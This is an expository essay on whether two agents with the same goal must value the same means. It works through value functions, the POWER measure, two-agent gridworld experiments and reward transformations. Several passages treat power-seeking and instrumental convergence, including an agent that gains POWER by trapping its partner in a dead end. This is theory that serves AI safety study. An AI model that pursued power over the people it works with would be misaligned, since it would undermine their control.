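# Whether two agents with the same goal must value the same means

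## Goals, means and how a state is valued

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps bring about a terminal goal. A traveller who wants to cross a river may want a boat, but lose interest in it after seeing a bridge. Suppose two agents, H and A, act over many steps in the same world and want exactly the same final outcome. Must they also want the same things along the way? In much of the literature, H is a human and A is an AI assistant, but the question applies to any two agents.

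Two agents with the same terminal goal may value the same means differently, even though an instrumental goal takes all its worth from the terminal goal it serves. If H and A both want a house on a certain plot, both want bricks delivered there. But the worth of the bricks depends on the wish for a house and also on who can lay them, how long the work takes, how much a delay matters and what the other builder is going to do. Identifying which of these factors can lead two agents to value the bricks differently requires an exact account of what a means is worth.

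### A world in steps

The usual account starts from the Markov decision process, a model of one agent making a sequence of choices. It has five parts. The first two are a set of states, each a full description of the world at a moment, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action; "Markov" means that earlier history makes no further difference. A reward function R represents the terminal goal by assigning a number to each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35 now.

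A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. The value of a state s under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Here E stands for the average over all the courses events might take, weighted by their probabilities. The value of an option, that is, of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, is

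Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P gives their probabilities. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and the study of learning agents, writes both formulas in a slightly more general form, in which the reward may depend on the action too.

If the agent follows the best policy available to it, V(s) is the largest of the values Q(s, a) over the actions available at s. This gives one equation per state, and Garrido-Merchán restates the standard result that these equations have exactly one solution when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. For a single agent, the transition probabilities, the reward function and γ therefore determine a unique value for each state.

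Take a corridor with a key in it and a treasure three steps beyond the key. The treasure carries a reward of 1, nothing else carries any, and the episode ends when the agent reaches it. An agent that holds the key and walks on collects 0 now, 0 after one step, 0 after two and 1 after three, so

V(holding the key) = 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729

although the key itself earns nothing. Now put the agent next to the key and let picking it up take one step. Picking it up at once has Q = 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.656. Idling for a step and picking it up afterwards has Q = 0.9 × 0.656 ≈ 0.590. The agent prefers to take the key now, and the formula also gives the size of the preference.

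Chance changes the value of a means in the same way. Garrido-Merchán considers a slippery corridor in which each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. If the treasure hunter has to cross this corridor, the value v of standing one step from the treasure satisfies v = 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2v), which gives v ≈ 0.878. Over three such steps the factors multiply, so the key is worth 0.878³ ≈ 0.677, compared with 0.729 on a dry floor. The treasure is as desirable as before, but the key is worth less because each step towards the treasure can now fail.

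An agent's instrumental preference is its ranking of states by V, or of options by Q. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses much the same notion, in a decision tree where only the final outcomes have utility. An agent that maximises expected utility ranks the branches available to it by the best prospect each leaves open. That ranking does not depend on which other branches are available or on the agent's past choices, so each agent has a single ranking that can be compared with another agent's.

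### Two agents in one world

With two agents, the state has to describe both of them. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the joint states as all combinations of one agent's state with the other's. Two agents that can each stand on any of nine cells have 81 joint positions. The joint state also includes who holds what, so "H has the key" and "A has the key" are different states. H and A each have a policy, and the two policies together form a joint policy.

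V now depends on both policies, so a joint state has no definite value until we specify or assume how the partner will behave. Suppose H and A each receive 1 if anyone reaches the treasure, and A holds the key. If A's policy is to walk on, the state is worth 0.729 to H, even if H does nothing. If A's policy is to stand still and H has no way of getting the key, the same state is worth nothing to H.

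In a common-payoff game, every outcome gives all players the same payoff. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013) gives the example of a user who assigns several robots to one task, each with the user's own utility function. No player in such a game can gain by making another worse off. The idea of a best joint policy also makes sense in these games, though not in games in general. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "optimal policy pair" for a pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

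Two agents with the same goal may have more than one optimal pair of policies. In Boutilier's smallest example, two agents each go left or right, and both receive 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 otherwise. When their moves never fail, "both left" and "both right" are each optimal and worth 1. If each agent instead tosses its own fair coin to choose, they meet half the time and the expected payoff is ½. Yet neither agent can improve on this alone, because left and right are equally good against a partner who tosses a fair coin. In game theory, each policy is called a best response to the other because it earns as much as any policy could, given what the partner does. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) notes that every optimal pair consists of mutual best responses. The converse is false, since the coin-tossing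 policies are mutual best responses but are not optimal.

When both agents see the whole state, a common-payoff game closely resembles a single-agent problem. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) describes it as an ordinary Markov decision process in which several agents each choose part of the action. A planner who controlled both agents could solve it with single-agent methods and would arrive at a single table of values. This is the mathematical form of the intuition that agents with the same goal must value the same means. Garrido-Merchán cautions that the reduction preserves the best attainable value but does not settle how two agents who choose separately come to pick actions from the same optimal pair.

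### Usefulness before the goal is known

V and Q are defined for a particular goal. When the goal is unknown, or the question is whether a position is useful in general, it helps to average over many reward functions. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) justify this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* on the practical ground that people may deploy a system in a familiar environment without knowing exactly which reward it will pursue. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI who ran gridworld experiments on the subject in 2022, describes the same situation from the agent's side. Someone who will have a goal tomorrow, but doesn't yet know which, does well to collect money, contacts and knowledge today. Tarsney models this ignorance with a randomly drawn utility function that favours no outcome in advance, so any assignment of utilities is as likely as the same utilities shuffled among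 the outcomes.

Turner and colleagues call their measure POWER. For an agent with discount factor γ and reward functions R drawn from a distribution D, the POWER of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

where V_R(s) is the value of s to an agent that pursues R as well as possible, and E averages over the draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it starts in and should get no credit for a lucky one. The factor in front keeps the result finite. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step for ever has a value of 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Take away the first reward, multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, and what remains is exactly 1.

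Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A state the agent cannot leave has a POWER of ½, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, the POWER is ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The largest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1).

An agent on a 3×3 grid can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right. If it is so impatient that only the next step counts, its POWER depends on how many cells it can occupy at that step, including the one it is already on. There are three such cells from a corner, four from the middle of an edge and five from the centre, so the POWERs are close to 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. For an agent that looks further ahead, distance also matters. The centre still has the most POWER, since no cell is more than two steps away from it, while a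 corner is four steps from the opposite corner. On larger maps, how far the agent looks ahead changes the pattern of POWER. Harris computed the values for the 3×3 grid and found more POWER wherever more options were close by.

High POWER does not make a state attractive to an agent that already has a goal. Suppose one corner of the grid gives a reward of 1 per step and every other cell gives none, with γ = 0.9. The corner then has a value of 10, the edge cells next to it 9, and the centre 8.1, the reverse of their POWER ranking. When a reader asked Harris why one should average over goals, given that a machine devoted to paperclips has only one, he replied that agents with very different goals pass through the same high-POWER states, then use up that POWER as they move towards their own goals.

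POWER also depends on the distribution D. Turner and colleagues point out that even a dead end has the highest POWER if the only reward function in D is one that rewards being there. Tarsney proves, for a broader class of measures, that some options cannot be ranked by power without substantive information about the agent's final goals. This affects how to interpret the 2022 experiments, which extended POWER to two agents and compared their averages. Two agents may assign the same POWER to every state and still head for different cells if their actual goals differ. Agreement in V for each goal is a stronger condition than agreement in POWER.

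### What "the same goal" can mean

So far "the same goal" has meant equal payoffs, but people use the phrase for at least three relations between two reward functions, and the answer depends on which one they mean.

The strictest sense of "same goal" is identity, where H and A assign the same number to every joint state, R_H(s) = R_A(s). Both score 1 if the treasure reaches the museum, no matter who carried it there, and both score 0 if it falls into the sea. A game with identical rewards like these is called a common-payoff game.

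Perfect correlation is a looser relation. Suppose H scores 1 for silver and 2 for gold, while A scores 10 for silver and 20 for gold. The two sets of rewards rise and fall together along a straight line, so their correlation coefficient is 1, although the numbers differ. If A's rewards are ten times H's in every state of the world, then under the same joint policy A's V for each state is also ten times H's, and both agents rank the states in the same order. But correlation doesn't measure the sizes of the rewards, which an agent needs to know when it has to trade one reward against another.

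The third relation is between sentences. H and A may both sincerely say "I want to own the treasure", and in ordinary speech they then have the same goal. But their reward functions differ, because "I" refers to H when H says it and to A when A says it. Boutilier's notation shows this difference. He writes the utility of a state s as U(s) in a common-payoff game, and as U(s, i), the utility of s to agent i, to allow for competition. In the corridor with one treasure and one key, if H holds the key and is about to walk on, the state is worth 0.729 to H and nothing to A. If A holds the key and is about to walk on instead, the values are reversed. The two agents therefore rank the joint states in opposite orders.

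## Two agents on a small grid with identical rewards

H and A are most likely to agree about means when their rewards are identical, because they then want the same outcomes to the same degree. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) sets out a way to measure what a joint state is worth to each of two agents, and first applies it to the 3×3 grid. When H and A had the same reward at every joint state, they also had the same POWER at every joint state. A few lines of algebra show why, and what else must be equal besides the rewards.

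### How the agents learned

The grid has 81 joint states, and both agents move at once at every step. They may share a cell, and neither can block the other. For each run, the experimenters drew a reward for every joint state, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. H's reward therefore depends on where A stands, even though A cannot block H's moves. For example, "H in the corner, A in the centre" may give a reward of 0.9, while "H in the corner, A on an edge" gives 0.2.

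The agents learned one after the other. While H was learning, A took each available move with equal probability. H found the best policy for its reward function, treating A's random moves as part of the environment. The experimenters then froze H's policy and gave A a reward function, and A found its best policy given H's fixed policy. They repeated this for many sampled pairs of reward functions. According to Harris, the policies came from value iteration, a method that starts with rough values for all states and repeatedly updates each one using the values of its successor states until the values converge.

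Training the agents in sequence, with the first one frozen, models a human (H) who learned to live in nature before any advanced AI existed, and an AI (A) that learns so much faster than the human that the human seems to stand still. It also avoids ambiguity, because a game may have several pairs of mutual best responses, and each pair can give a joint state s a different value. "The value of s when both play well" may therefore not be a single number.

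### POWER for two agents

Once both agents have policies, the experiment assigns each of them a POWER at every joint state s:

POWER_H(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V_H(s) − R_H(s) ]

POWER_A(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V_A(s) − R_A(s) ]

V_H(s) is the discounted reward that H collects from s onwards when H follows its frozen policy and A follows its trained one. V_A(s) is the discounted reward that A collects under the same two policies, computed with A's reward function. E is the average over the sampled pairs (R_H, R_A) and the policies each pair produced. The subtraction and the factor in front serve the same purpose as in the one-agent definition. Harris and Suo print R_A(s) in the formula for H where it should be R_H(s), but both rewards average ½, so the error does not change any numbers.

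V means something slightly different in each formula. A learned against the same policy that H follows, so V_A is the most that A could get from s with that partner. H learned beside a random mover but now acts beside a trained one, so its policy may be a poor one in the new circumstances, and V_H measures how well that policy does. In Turner and colleagues' one-agent definition, V was always the best attainable value.

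Two correlation coefficients summarise a run. β is the correlation between R_H and R_A, and α is the correlation between POWER_H and POWER_A across the joint states. The experimenters call β a crude measure of how much two goals agree, but its crudeness doesn't matter when the rewards are identical.

### What happened with identical rewards

In this setting β = 1, and α also came out as 1. H and A had equal POWER at each of the 81 joint states, so plotting one agent's POWER against the other's gave a straight line.

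H's POWER was highest when H stood in the centre, lower on an edge and lowest in a corner, as for a single agent. It also rose when A moved from a corner to an edge and from an edge to the centre. Surprisingly, A's position mattered more than H's own. H's POWER was slightly higher with A in the centre and H in the top left corner (0.9206) than with H in the centre and A in a corner (0.9139).

The experimenters interpret this as H trusting A to look after H's interests more capably than H can. This is trust only in a loose sense, since H never considered a trained A while it was learning. The order of training explains the result more simply. A chose its moves knowing H's policy, whereas H chose its own expecting a partner who moved at random, so A makes better use of extra room. Because the two agents' POWERs are equal, A's POWER at the two states is also 0.9206 and 0.9139. A has the same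 slight preference for being in the centre, so H is making no sacrifice.

The preference also depends on A performing as computed. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, warn that cooperative learning algorithms which optimise only the task reward can concentrate power. On the grid, if a central A breaks down and stands still, it is worth no more to H than any other motionless partner. The figure of 0.9206 does not allow for breakdowns.

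### What changed when the goals were unrelated

For comparison, the experimenters drew the two reward functions independently, so β = 0. α was about −0.5, although one might expect it to be about 0 as well. H's POWER was highest with H in the centre and A in a corner, and it fell if A moved to the centre too. A's POWER depended on A's own position and hardly at all on H's. So H lost POWER where A gained it, even though the agents could not obstruct each other and had no conflict over any outcome.

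A one-step version of the experiment, small enough to work out by hand, reproduces these patterns. Suppose both agents care only about the next reward, so that POWER is simply the reward they can expect at the next step. H has one or two options, A has one or two, and each combination leads to a joint state with its own random reward between 0 and 1. H picks the option with the better average over A's possible moves, because it learned beside a random A. A knows which option H will pick and chooses the move that suits A best. Averaging over all reward functions gives these POWERs:

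| Options open to H and to A | Identical rewards, both agents | Independent rewards, H | Independent rewards, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| H one, A one | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| H two, A one | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| H one, A two | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| H two, A two | 0.783 | 0.617 | 0.667 |

With identical rewards, giving either agent another option helps both. With independent rewards, A takes the better of its own moves whatever H does, so A's POWER doesn't depend on H's options. But when H has two moves, it does worse if A also has two (0.617) than if A has one (0.667). Because A's goal is unrelated to H's, A's choices are effectively random for H, so H can only choose between averages of two rewards. Averages vary less than single rewards, so the better of two averages tends to be lower than the better of two single rewards. Across the four rows, the correlation between the agents'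 POWERs is about −0.17. The correlation in the experiment is also negative, though its grid has more options and more steps.

The small version also supports the explanation of why A's position matters more. When the agents have identical rewards and one has three options while the other has two, the expected reward is about 0.834 if A has three and 0.829 if H does.

Harris and Suo then tested a larger map, a maze with 31 open cells and 961 joint states, using only independent rewards. α was about −0.54 for short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and about −0.32 for far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). When they barred the agents from sharing a cell, α rose to about −0.45 for the short-sighted agents and fell to about the same value for the far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both did badly when they stood next to each other, so they had a shared interest in staying apart. A far-sighted A had its highest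 POWER where it could shut H into a dead-end corridor, which increased the conflict between them.

Between unrelated and identical goals, the experimenters interpolated by a lottery. With probability β they gave A exactly H's reward function, and with probability 1 − β an independent one. On the 3×3 grid α rose from about −0.5 to 1 as β rose from 0 to 1, and it crossed zero near β = 0.2. It's tempting to read this as the amount of shared purpose two agents need before their instrumental preferences stop conflicting. The experimenters caution that the shape of the curve depends strongly on how they interpolated. Under the lottery, the POWER of each state is just a weighted average of its two extreme values:

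POWER at β = β × (POWER with identical rewards) + (1 − β) × (POWER with independent rewards)

At β = 0.2, one pair of agents in five has the same goal and the other four have unrelated goals, so no pair has goals that overlap only slightly. The crossing might fall elsewhere if the two agents' rewards were weakly similar in every draw. Gladstone AI has released the code for these experiments as a toolkit named POWERplay, which others could use to test different schemes.

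### Why the values had to be equal

The negative correlation for unrelated goals is a finding about particular maps and a particular order of training. The equality for identical goals follows from the set-up, as the experimenters point out, and can be proved without running the code.

Fix any joint policy and a starting state s. Together with the transition probabilities, they determine how likely each course of events s₀, s₁, s₂, … is, where s₀ = s. Each agent's value is an average over those courses:

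V_H(s) = E[ R_H(s₀) + γR_H(s₁) + γ²R_H(s₂) + … ]

V_A(s) = E[ R_A(s₀) + γR_A(s₁) + γ²R_A(s₂) + … ]

The E in both lines is the same average, because H and A live through the same events. Both agents are in the joint state s₁ at the same moment, and R_H(s₁) = R_A(s₁) because the rewards are identical at every joint state. The second terms are therefore equal, and so are the third terms and every later pair. If one course of events passes through states that pay 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 and then ends, it contributes 0.2 + 0.63 + 0.324 = 1.154 to each agent at γ = 0.9. Two sums with the same terms and the same weights are the same sum, so

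V_H(s) = V_A(s) for every joint state s.

The agents also agree about the value of each option, because every number in the formula for Q is now the same for both. If H values going left more than going right, A also prefers that H go left, and by the same margin. Their POWER values are equal too, because both calculations subtract the same R(s), multiply by the same factor, and average over the same draws.

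The argument holds for any joint policy, whether both agents play well, both stand still forever, or one acts at random. It also holds for each reward function separately, which is a stronger result than the equal POWERs found in the experiment. The map doesn't matter either. In the maze with its blocking rule, two agents with identical rewards would still have equal values, so if A gained by trapping H in the corridor, H would gain the same amount.

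Two agents can agree on the value of their situation even when that value is low. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), an earlier attempt to define POWER for several players, dealt with single-move games. It defines a player's POWER as the most the player can expect to gain given what the others do, averaged over the goals it might have. Jacob Stavrianos, who carried out that project, proved that when the players' rewards always add up to a constant, their POWERs add up to at least that constant, and to exactly that constant only if all of them play best responses. He also conjectured that when the players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the total they would have if each player's partners did whatever that player wished. Boutilier's coin-tossers, who meet only half the time, are a counterexample unless one adds some condition on how the players choose. Both have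 a POWER of ½, so they agree on the value of their situation, but each would have a POWER of 1 if the other did what it wished.

### The values that guided H

The derivation needs the same joint policy in both lines. The experiment meets this requirement when it computes POWER, since it evaluates H and A under the two policies they actually follow. But H chose its policy using values calculated for a world in which A moves at random. Those values differ from the ones that turned out equal to A's, and they can put states in a different order.

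Suppose H can enter one of two rooms, and both agents receive the same rewards. In the left room, the next step gives a reward of 0.6 whatever A does. In the right room, A has two moves, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. If A moves at random, the expected reward is 0.6 in the left room and 0.5 in the right, so H learns to go left. A then learns its policy, under which it would choose the move with a reward of 1 if H entered the right room. The reported values for both agents are then 0.6 for the left room and 1 for the right. By the experiment's measure, both agents prefer the right room, even though H still goes left.

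The one-step table shows the same thing on average. While H was learning, its expected rewards in the four rows were 0.500, 0.667, 0.500 and 0.617. These match the column for H with independent rewards, because a random partner helps H no more than one with an unrelated goal. When H had two options, its expected reward was therefore higher beside an A with one move (0.667) than beside an A with two (0.617). In the reported values for identical rewards, an A with two moves is better, at 0.783 against 0.667. The values that shaped H's behaviour were thus lower when A had more freedom of movement, while A's own values were higher, even though the two agents had the same goal in every draw.

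H's mistaken expectation also lowers the average reward both agents get. If they had planned together in the row where each has two options, they would have picked the best of four rewards, which averages 0.8. They average 0.783 because H sometimes chooses the wrong option, and A can then only pick the better of the two remaining rewards.

So the equality holds from the perspective of an outside observer who knows both policies. It holds between the agents' own preferences only if each agent evaluates states with a correct forecast of the other's behavior. A had such a forecast because it learned against H's real policy, but H lacked one. When a reader asked whether agents with the same goal might still arm themselves against each other, the reply was that the model offers little insight into imperfect information.

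### What the equality requires

Turner and colleagues write the value of a state in a form that helps to sort out the requirements. For each state s′ they add up how often the agent can expect to be there, counting a visit t steps away as γᵗ. Call the result the weight w(s′). In the corridor with the key, the treasure had a weight of 0.729 for an agent three steps away. The value of the starting state is then each state's weight times its reward, summed over all states. If H and A have their own weights and their own rewards, the gap between their values splits into two parts:

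V_H − V_A = Σ w_H(s′) × [R_H(s′) − R_A(s′)] + Σ [w_H(s′) − w_A(s′)] × R_A(s′)

The first sum comes from disagreement about what states are worth in themselves. The second comes from disagreement about how likely and how soon the agents are to reach them. Both sums vanish, and the values are equal, under the following conditions:

- The agents receive the same rewards at the same moments. If A were paid a step later than H for the same event, A's terms would carry an extra factor γ.
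- They discount at the same rate. Modellers often drop this assumption: *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which describes a robot interacting with several people, gives each person a separate discount factor.
- Their goal does not depend on who holds it. Strictly, this is part of having the same rewards at every joint state, but it deserves its own line because two people can state their goals in the same words and still fail it.
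- They have the same beliefs about the world, meaning both the state they are in and what each action is likely to bring about.
- They expect the same behaviour from both agents. H's forecast of A has to match the policy A expects to follow, and A's forecast of H has to match H's.
- They turn beliefs into values in the same way. The formula takes an average over possible courses of events. An agent that judged every state by its worst possible outcome would get different values from the same weights and rewards.

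Together these conditions are sufficient, but none is necessary in every world, because a difference between the agents may have no effect. The agents may assign different rewards to a state that neither will ever reach, or H may wrongly believe that a door is locked when no useful route passes through it. If one treasure is the only source of reward and every step succeeds, a patient agent (γ = 0.9) and an impatient one (γ = 0.5) both rank the cells by their distance from it, although from three steps away the treasure is worth 0.729 to the first and 0.125 to the second. Different forecasts of A's actions don't matter if those actions affect no reward. An agent that judges plans by their worst case agrees with one that judges them by their average if only one case is possible. Two sailors who each want "me" to get home have the same rewards in practice if they can only survive or drown together.

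The guarantee still requires every condition on the list, because in other worlds failing one is enough to change a ranking. In the example with two rooms, H ranks the rooms differently from A only because H expects a random partner. In the corridor with a single treasure, the rankings differ only because each agent's goal refers to that agent.

Differences in reward and discounting can also offset each other. Suppose H values the treasure at 1 and discounts at γ = 0.9, while A values it at 2 and discounts at γ = 0.45. One step from the treasure, both agents value their position at 0.9. Two steps away, H values it at 0.81 and A at 0.405. An observer who compared them only at one step away would find that they agree, even though their rewards and discount factors differ.

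## Rewards that are perfectly correlated but not identical

Two agents can agree about every means without receiving the same numbers. Suppose A's reward at every joint state is a positive multiple of H's plus a constant:

R_A(s) = c × R_H(s) + k, with c > 0

Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. The conversion of Celsius into Fahrenheit is a familiar example. As with the silver and gold in the first section, A's rewards plotted against H's lie on one rising line, so their correlation is 1. If the process never ends, A collects the constant k at every step for ever, which is worth k/(1 − γ), so under any joint policy

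V_A(s) = c × V_H(s) + k/(1 − γ)

With c = 10, k = 3 and γ = 0.9, a state worth 1 to H is worth 40 to A, and a state worth 2 to H is worth 50 to A. A's value for a state is always 10 times H's plus 30, so both agents rank the states in the same order. Q changes in the same way as V, so they also rank options in the same order. They agree about gambles too. H prefers a state worth 1.6 to an even chance of the other two, which is worth 1.5. A has the same preference, since it values the state at 46 and the gamble at 45.

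### When the episode can end

Suppose H and A stand at a museum door with the treasure. At each step they can hand it over, which gives H a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or hold on to it, which gives H nothing. (Rewards can now depend on the whole step, that is, on the state, the action and the next state.) A gets whatever H gets plus 0.5 for every step until the episode ends, like a guide on a daily fee. At γ = 0.9 their values are:

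| Plan | H | A |
|---|---|---|
| Hand it over now | 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Hold on to it for ever | 0 | 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 |

H wants to hand over the treasure immediately, and A never wants to hand it over. If the door needs a key, H wants to find the key, while A prefers that it stay lost.

The fee does not add the same amount to every plan, because A collects it only while the episode lasts. In general

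V_A(s) = c × V_H(s) + k × T(s)

where T(s) is the expected number of steps still to come, with each step discounted like a reward. T is 1 if the agents hand the treasure over now and 10 if they never do. Any fee above 1/9 per step is enough to reverse A's preference.

A penalty for each step has the opposite effect and makes A hurry. Suppose the museum pays H 0.5 today or 1 at the next step. H prefers to wait, since 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.5. If A loses 1 at each step, handing over today is worth −0.5 to A and waiting is worth −1, so A prefers the lower price today.

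The agents would agree again if A went on collecting the fee after the episode ended, because handing over would then be worth 1 + 5 = 6 to A, against 5 for holding on. But the usual convention rules this out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the end of an episode as a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0. The rewards in the museum example are perfectly correlated only if we leave out that state. If we include it, H gets 0, 1 and 0 for the three kinds of step (holding on, handing over and the time afterwards), while A gets 0.5, 1.5 and 0, a correlation of about 0.94.

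### A different scale at each state

A correlation between two agents' rewards can compare a single pair of reward functions across states, or compare the rewards at a single state across many possible pairs of reward functions. Only the first kind of perfect correlation puts all the states on one line when one agent's reward is plotted against the other's.

Suppose H owns a shop in town and another at the harbour, and A manages both. Each week they can open only one. A's reward equals H's takings if they open the town shop, and twice H's takings if they open the harbour shop. Over many weeks, A's reward at each shop correlates perfectly with H's. But in a week when the town shop would bring H 0.6 and the harbour shop 0.5, A would get 0.6 from the town shop and 1.0 from the harbour shop. H would therefore rather open the town shop and wants the delivery van there, while A would rather open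 the harbour shop and wants the van at the harbour.

Pooling the results from the two shops reveals the problem. If the takings at each shop vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the correlation between the rewards across all weeks and both shops is about 0.83.

This difficulty could not arise in the gridworld experiments of 2022. Their reward correlation β was of the second kind, but both agents' rewards were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every state, so perfectly correlated rewards had to be equal.

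### The same order with different gaps

A rank correlation measures only how closely two lists of numbers match in order. It is 1 whenever a higher reward for H always means a higher reward for A, even if the relationship between the two rewards is not linear.

Let A's reward be the square of H's, with all of H's rewards between 0 and 1. Both agents then rank single outcomes in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose they can choose either a sure outcome that gives H a reward of 0.6 or a gamble that gives H an even chance of 1 or 0. Both agents value the gamble at 0.5. H values the sure outcome at 0.6 and prefers it, while A values it at only 0.36 and prefers the gamble. Similarly, if a rope makes the crossing safe but rules out the richest prize, H may want the rope while A wants to leave it behind.

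Even without chance, two agents that rank outcomes identically can prefer different plans, because they add up rewards over time. H prefers 0.6 now and 0.6 at the next step (1.14 in total at γ = 0.9) to a single reward of 1 now. A prefers the single reward, because for A the two smaller ones total only 0.684. Ranking outcomes identically is enough to ensure the same choice of plan only when each plan leads with certainty to one outcome and all the outcomes arrive at the same time.

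Skalse and colleagues also conclude that a machine that learns only which of two courses of events a person prefers, but not how strongly, may lack the information it needs to act well in a world with chance. The ordinary correlation coefficient can be close to 1 even when two rewards imply different strengths of preference. For rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the correlation between a reward and its square is about 0.97.

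### Paying for progress

In these three cases, the agents disagree even though their rewards are highly correlated. Agents can also agree about every choice when their rewards are very different.

People who train learning agents often add rewards for progress, because an agent that earns nothing until it reaches its goal may take a long time to get there. Badly chosen progress rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an experiment with a learning agent on a bicycle. The agent earned reward whenever it rode towards its goal and lost nothing when it rode away, so it learned to circle around its starting point.

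Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. It starts from a potential, which is a number Φ(s) for each state s. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. A cyclist who rides in a circle returns to the starting potential, so the gains and losses almost cancel when γ is close to 1.

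Let A's reward be H's reward plus F. Along any course of events s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted extras are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. So for any joint policy,

V_A(s) = V_H(s) − Φ(s)

Q_A(s, a) = Q_H(s, a) − Φ(s)

All the options at a state lose the same amount, so H and A rank them in the same order, with the same margins between them. Different states can lose different amounts, so the two agents may rank the states differently.

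The corridor from the first section shows how far this can go. The treasure pays H 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. Set the potential of each state to twice its value for H, with 0 for the state after the end:

| Steps to the treasure | V for H | Φ | V for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.458 | −0.729 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.620 | −0.810 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.800 | −0.900 |

A ranks these states in exactly the opposite order to H, but it still walks straight to the treasure. Two steps away, H values walking on at 0.81 and idling for a step first at 0.729, while A values them at −0.81 and −0.891. Both prefer walking on by 0.081.

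A gets a reward of 0 for walking forward, between about −0.15 and −0.18 for each step spent idling, and −1 for finishing. A is like someone with an unpleasant appointment that gets worse with every delay. If idling and walking forward are the only moves, the corridor has seven kinds of step, including the last one. Across them, the correlation between H's rewards and A's is about −0.97, yet the agents agree about every choice.

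Whether H and A "value the same means" therefore depends on what they are comparing. They agree about the options open to them at a given moment but disagree about states, which they may never get to choose between. Inside the corridor, A cannot act on its preference for being far from the treasure, because each move brings its own bonus or penalty. But if A could choose where to start without receiving a bonus for the choice, it would start three steps away, while H would start one step away.

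This also means that comparing state values can mislead. Across the three cells, V for H and V for A have a correlation of −1, which looks like complete conflict. The measure α in the 2022 experiments compares averages of state values, so it could mislead in the same way if the agents' rewards could include such bonuses.

The result also holds for separate decision-makers. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based bonuses do not change a game's Nash equilibria (sets of mutual best responses). This is true even if H and A start from a common payoff and receive different potential-based bonuses.

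Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the world, only their form of bonus and rescaling the reward are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Which differences matter

Reward functions can be sorted into classes, with two functions in the same class if they lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues did this for many kinds of result, because a machine that learns a person's goal from data can at best find the right class. The same classes give a range of meanings for "the same goal", from strict to loose.

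The strictest class they found for Q contains more than one reward function. Suppose opening a chest yields gold or lead with equal chance, and the two results lead to equally good futures apart from the reward. H gets 1 for gold and 0 for lead, while A gets 0.5 either way. Both value opening the chest at 0.5 plus the value of the same future, so their Q and V are equal everywhere, even though H cares what is in the chest and A does not. In general, moving reward between the possible results of an action leaves Q unchanged as long as the average reward stays the same.

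This agreement depends on the odds. If a new tool made gold certain, opening the chest would be worth 1 to H and still 0.5 to A, so H would want the tool and A would gain nothing from it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the odds in a new world differ from those in the old one, two reward functions that gave identical Q-values in the old world can give almost arbitrarily different expected rewards in the new one.

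In the weakest form of agreement, two reward functions may share only their best options. If H values three options at 3, 2 and 1 while A values them at 3, 1 and 2, both pick the first, but if it is unavailable, H picks the second and A picks the third. Skalse and colleagues suggest it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, since learning methods often fail to find the best one.

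The table compares these changes with the earlier ones. "Same" means that the ranking is unchanged in every world of the kind described, and "may differ" means that it changes in some.

| How A's reward differs from H's | Options at each state | States |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by a positive number | same | same |
| Constant added, process never ends | same | same |
| Reward moved between an action's possible results, same average | same | same |
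| Potential-based bonus | same | may differ |
| Any change that keeps the best options best | best ones same, others may differ | may differ |
| Constant added only until the episode ends | may differ | may differ |
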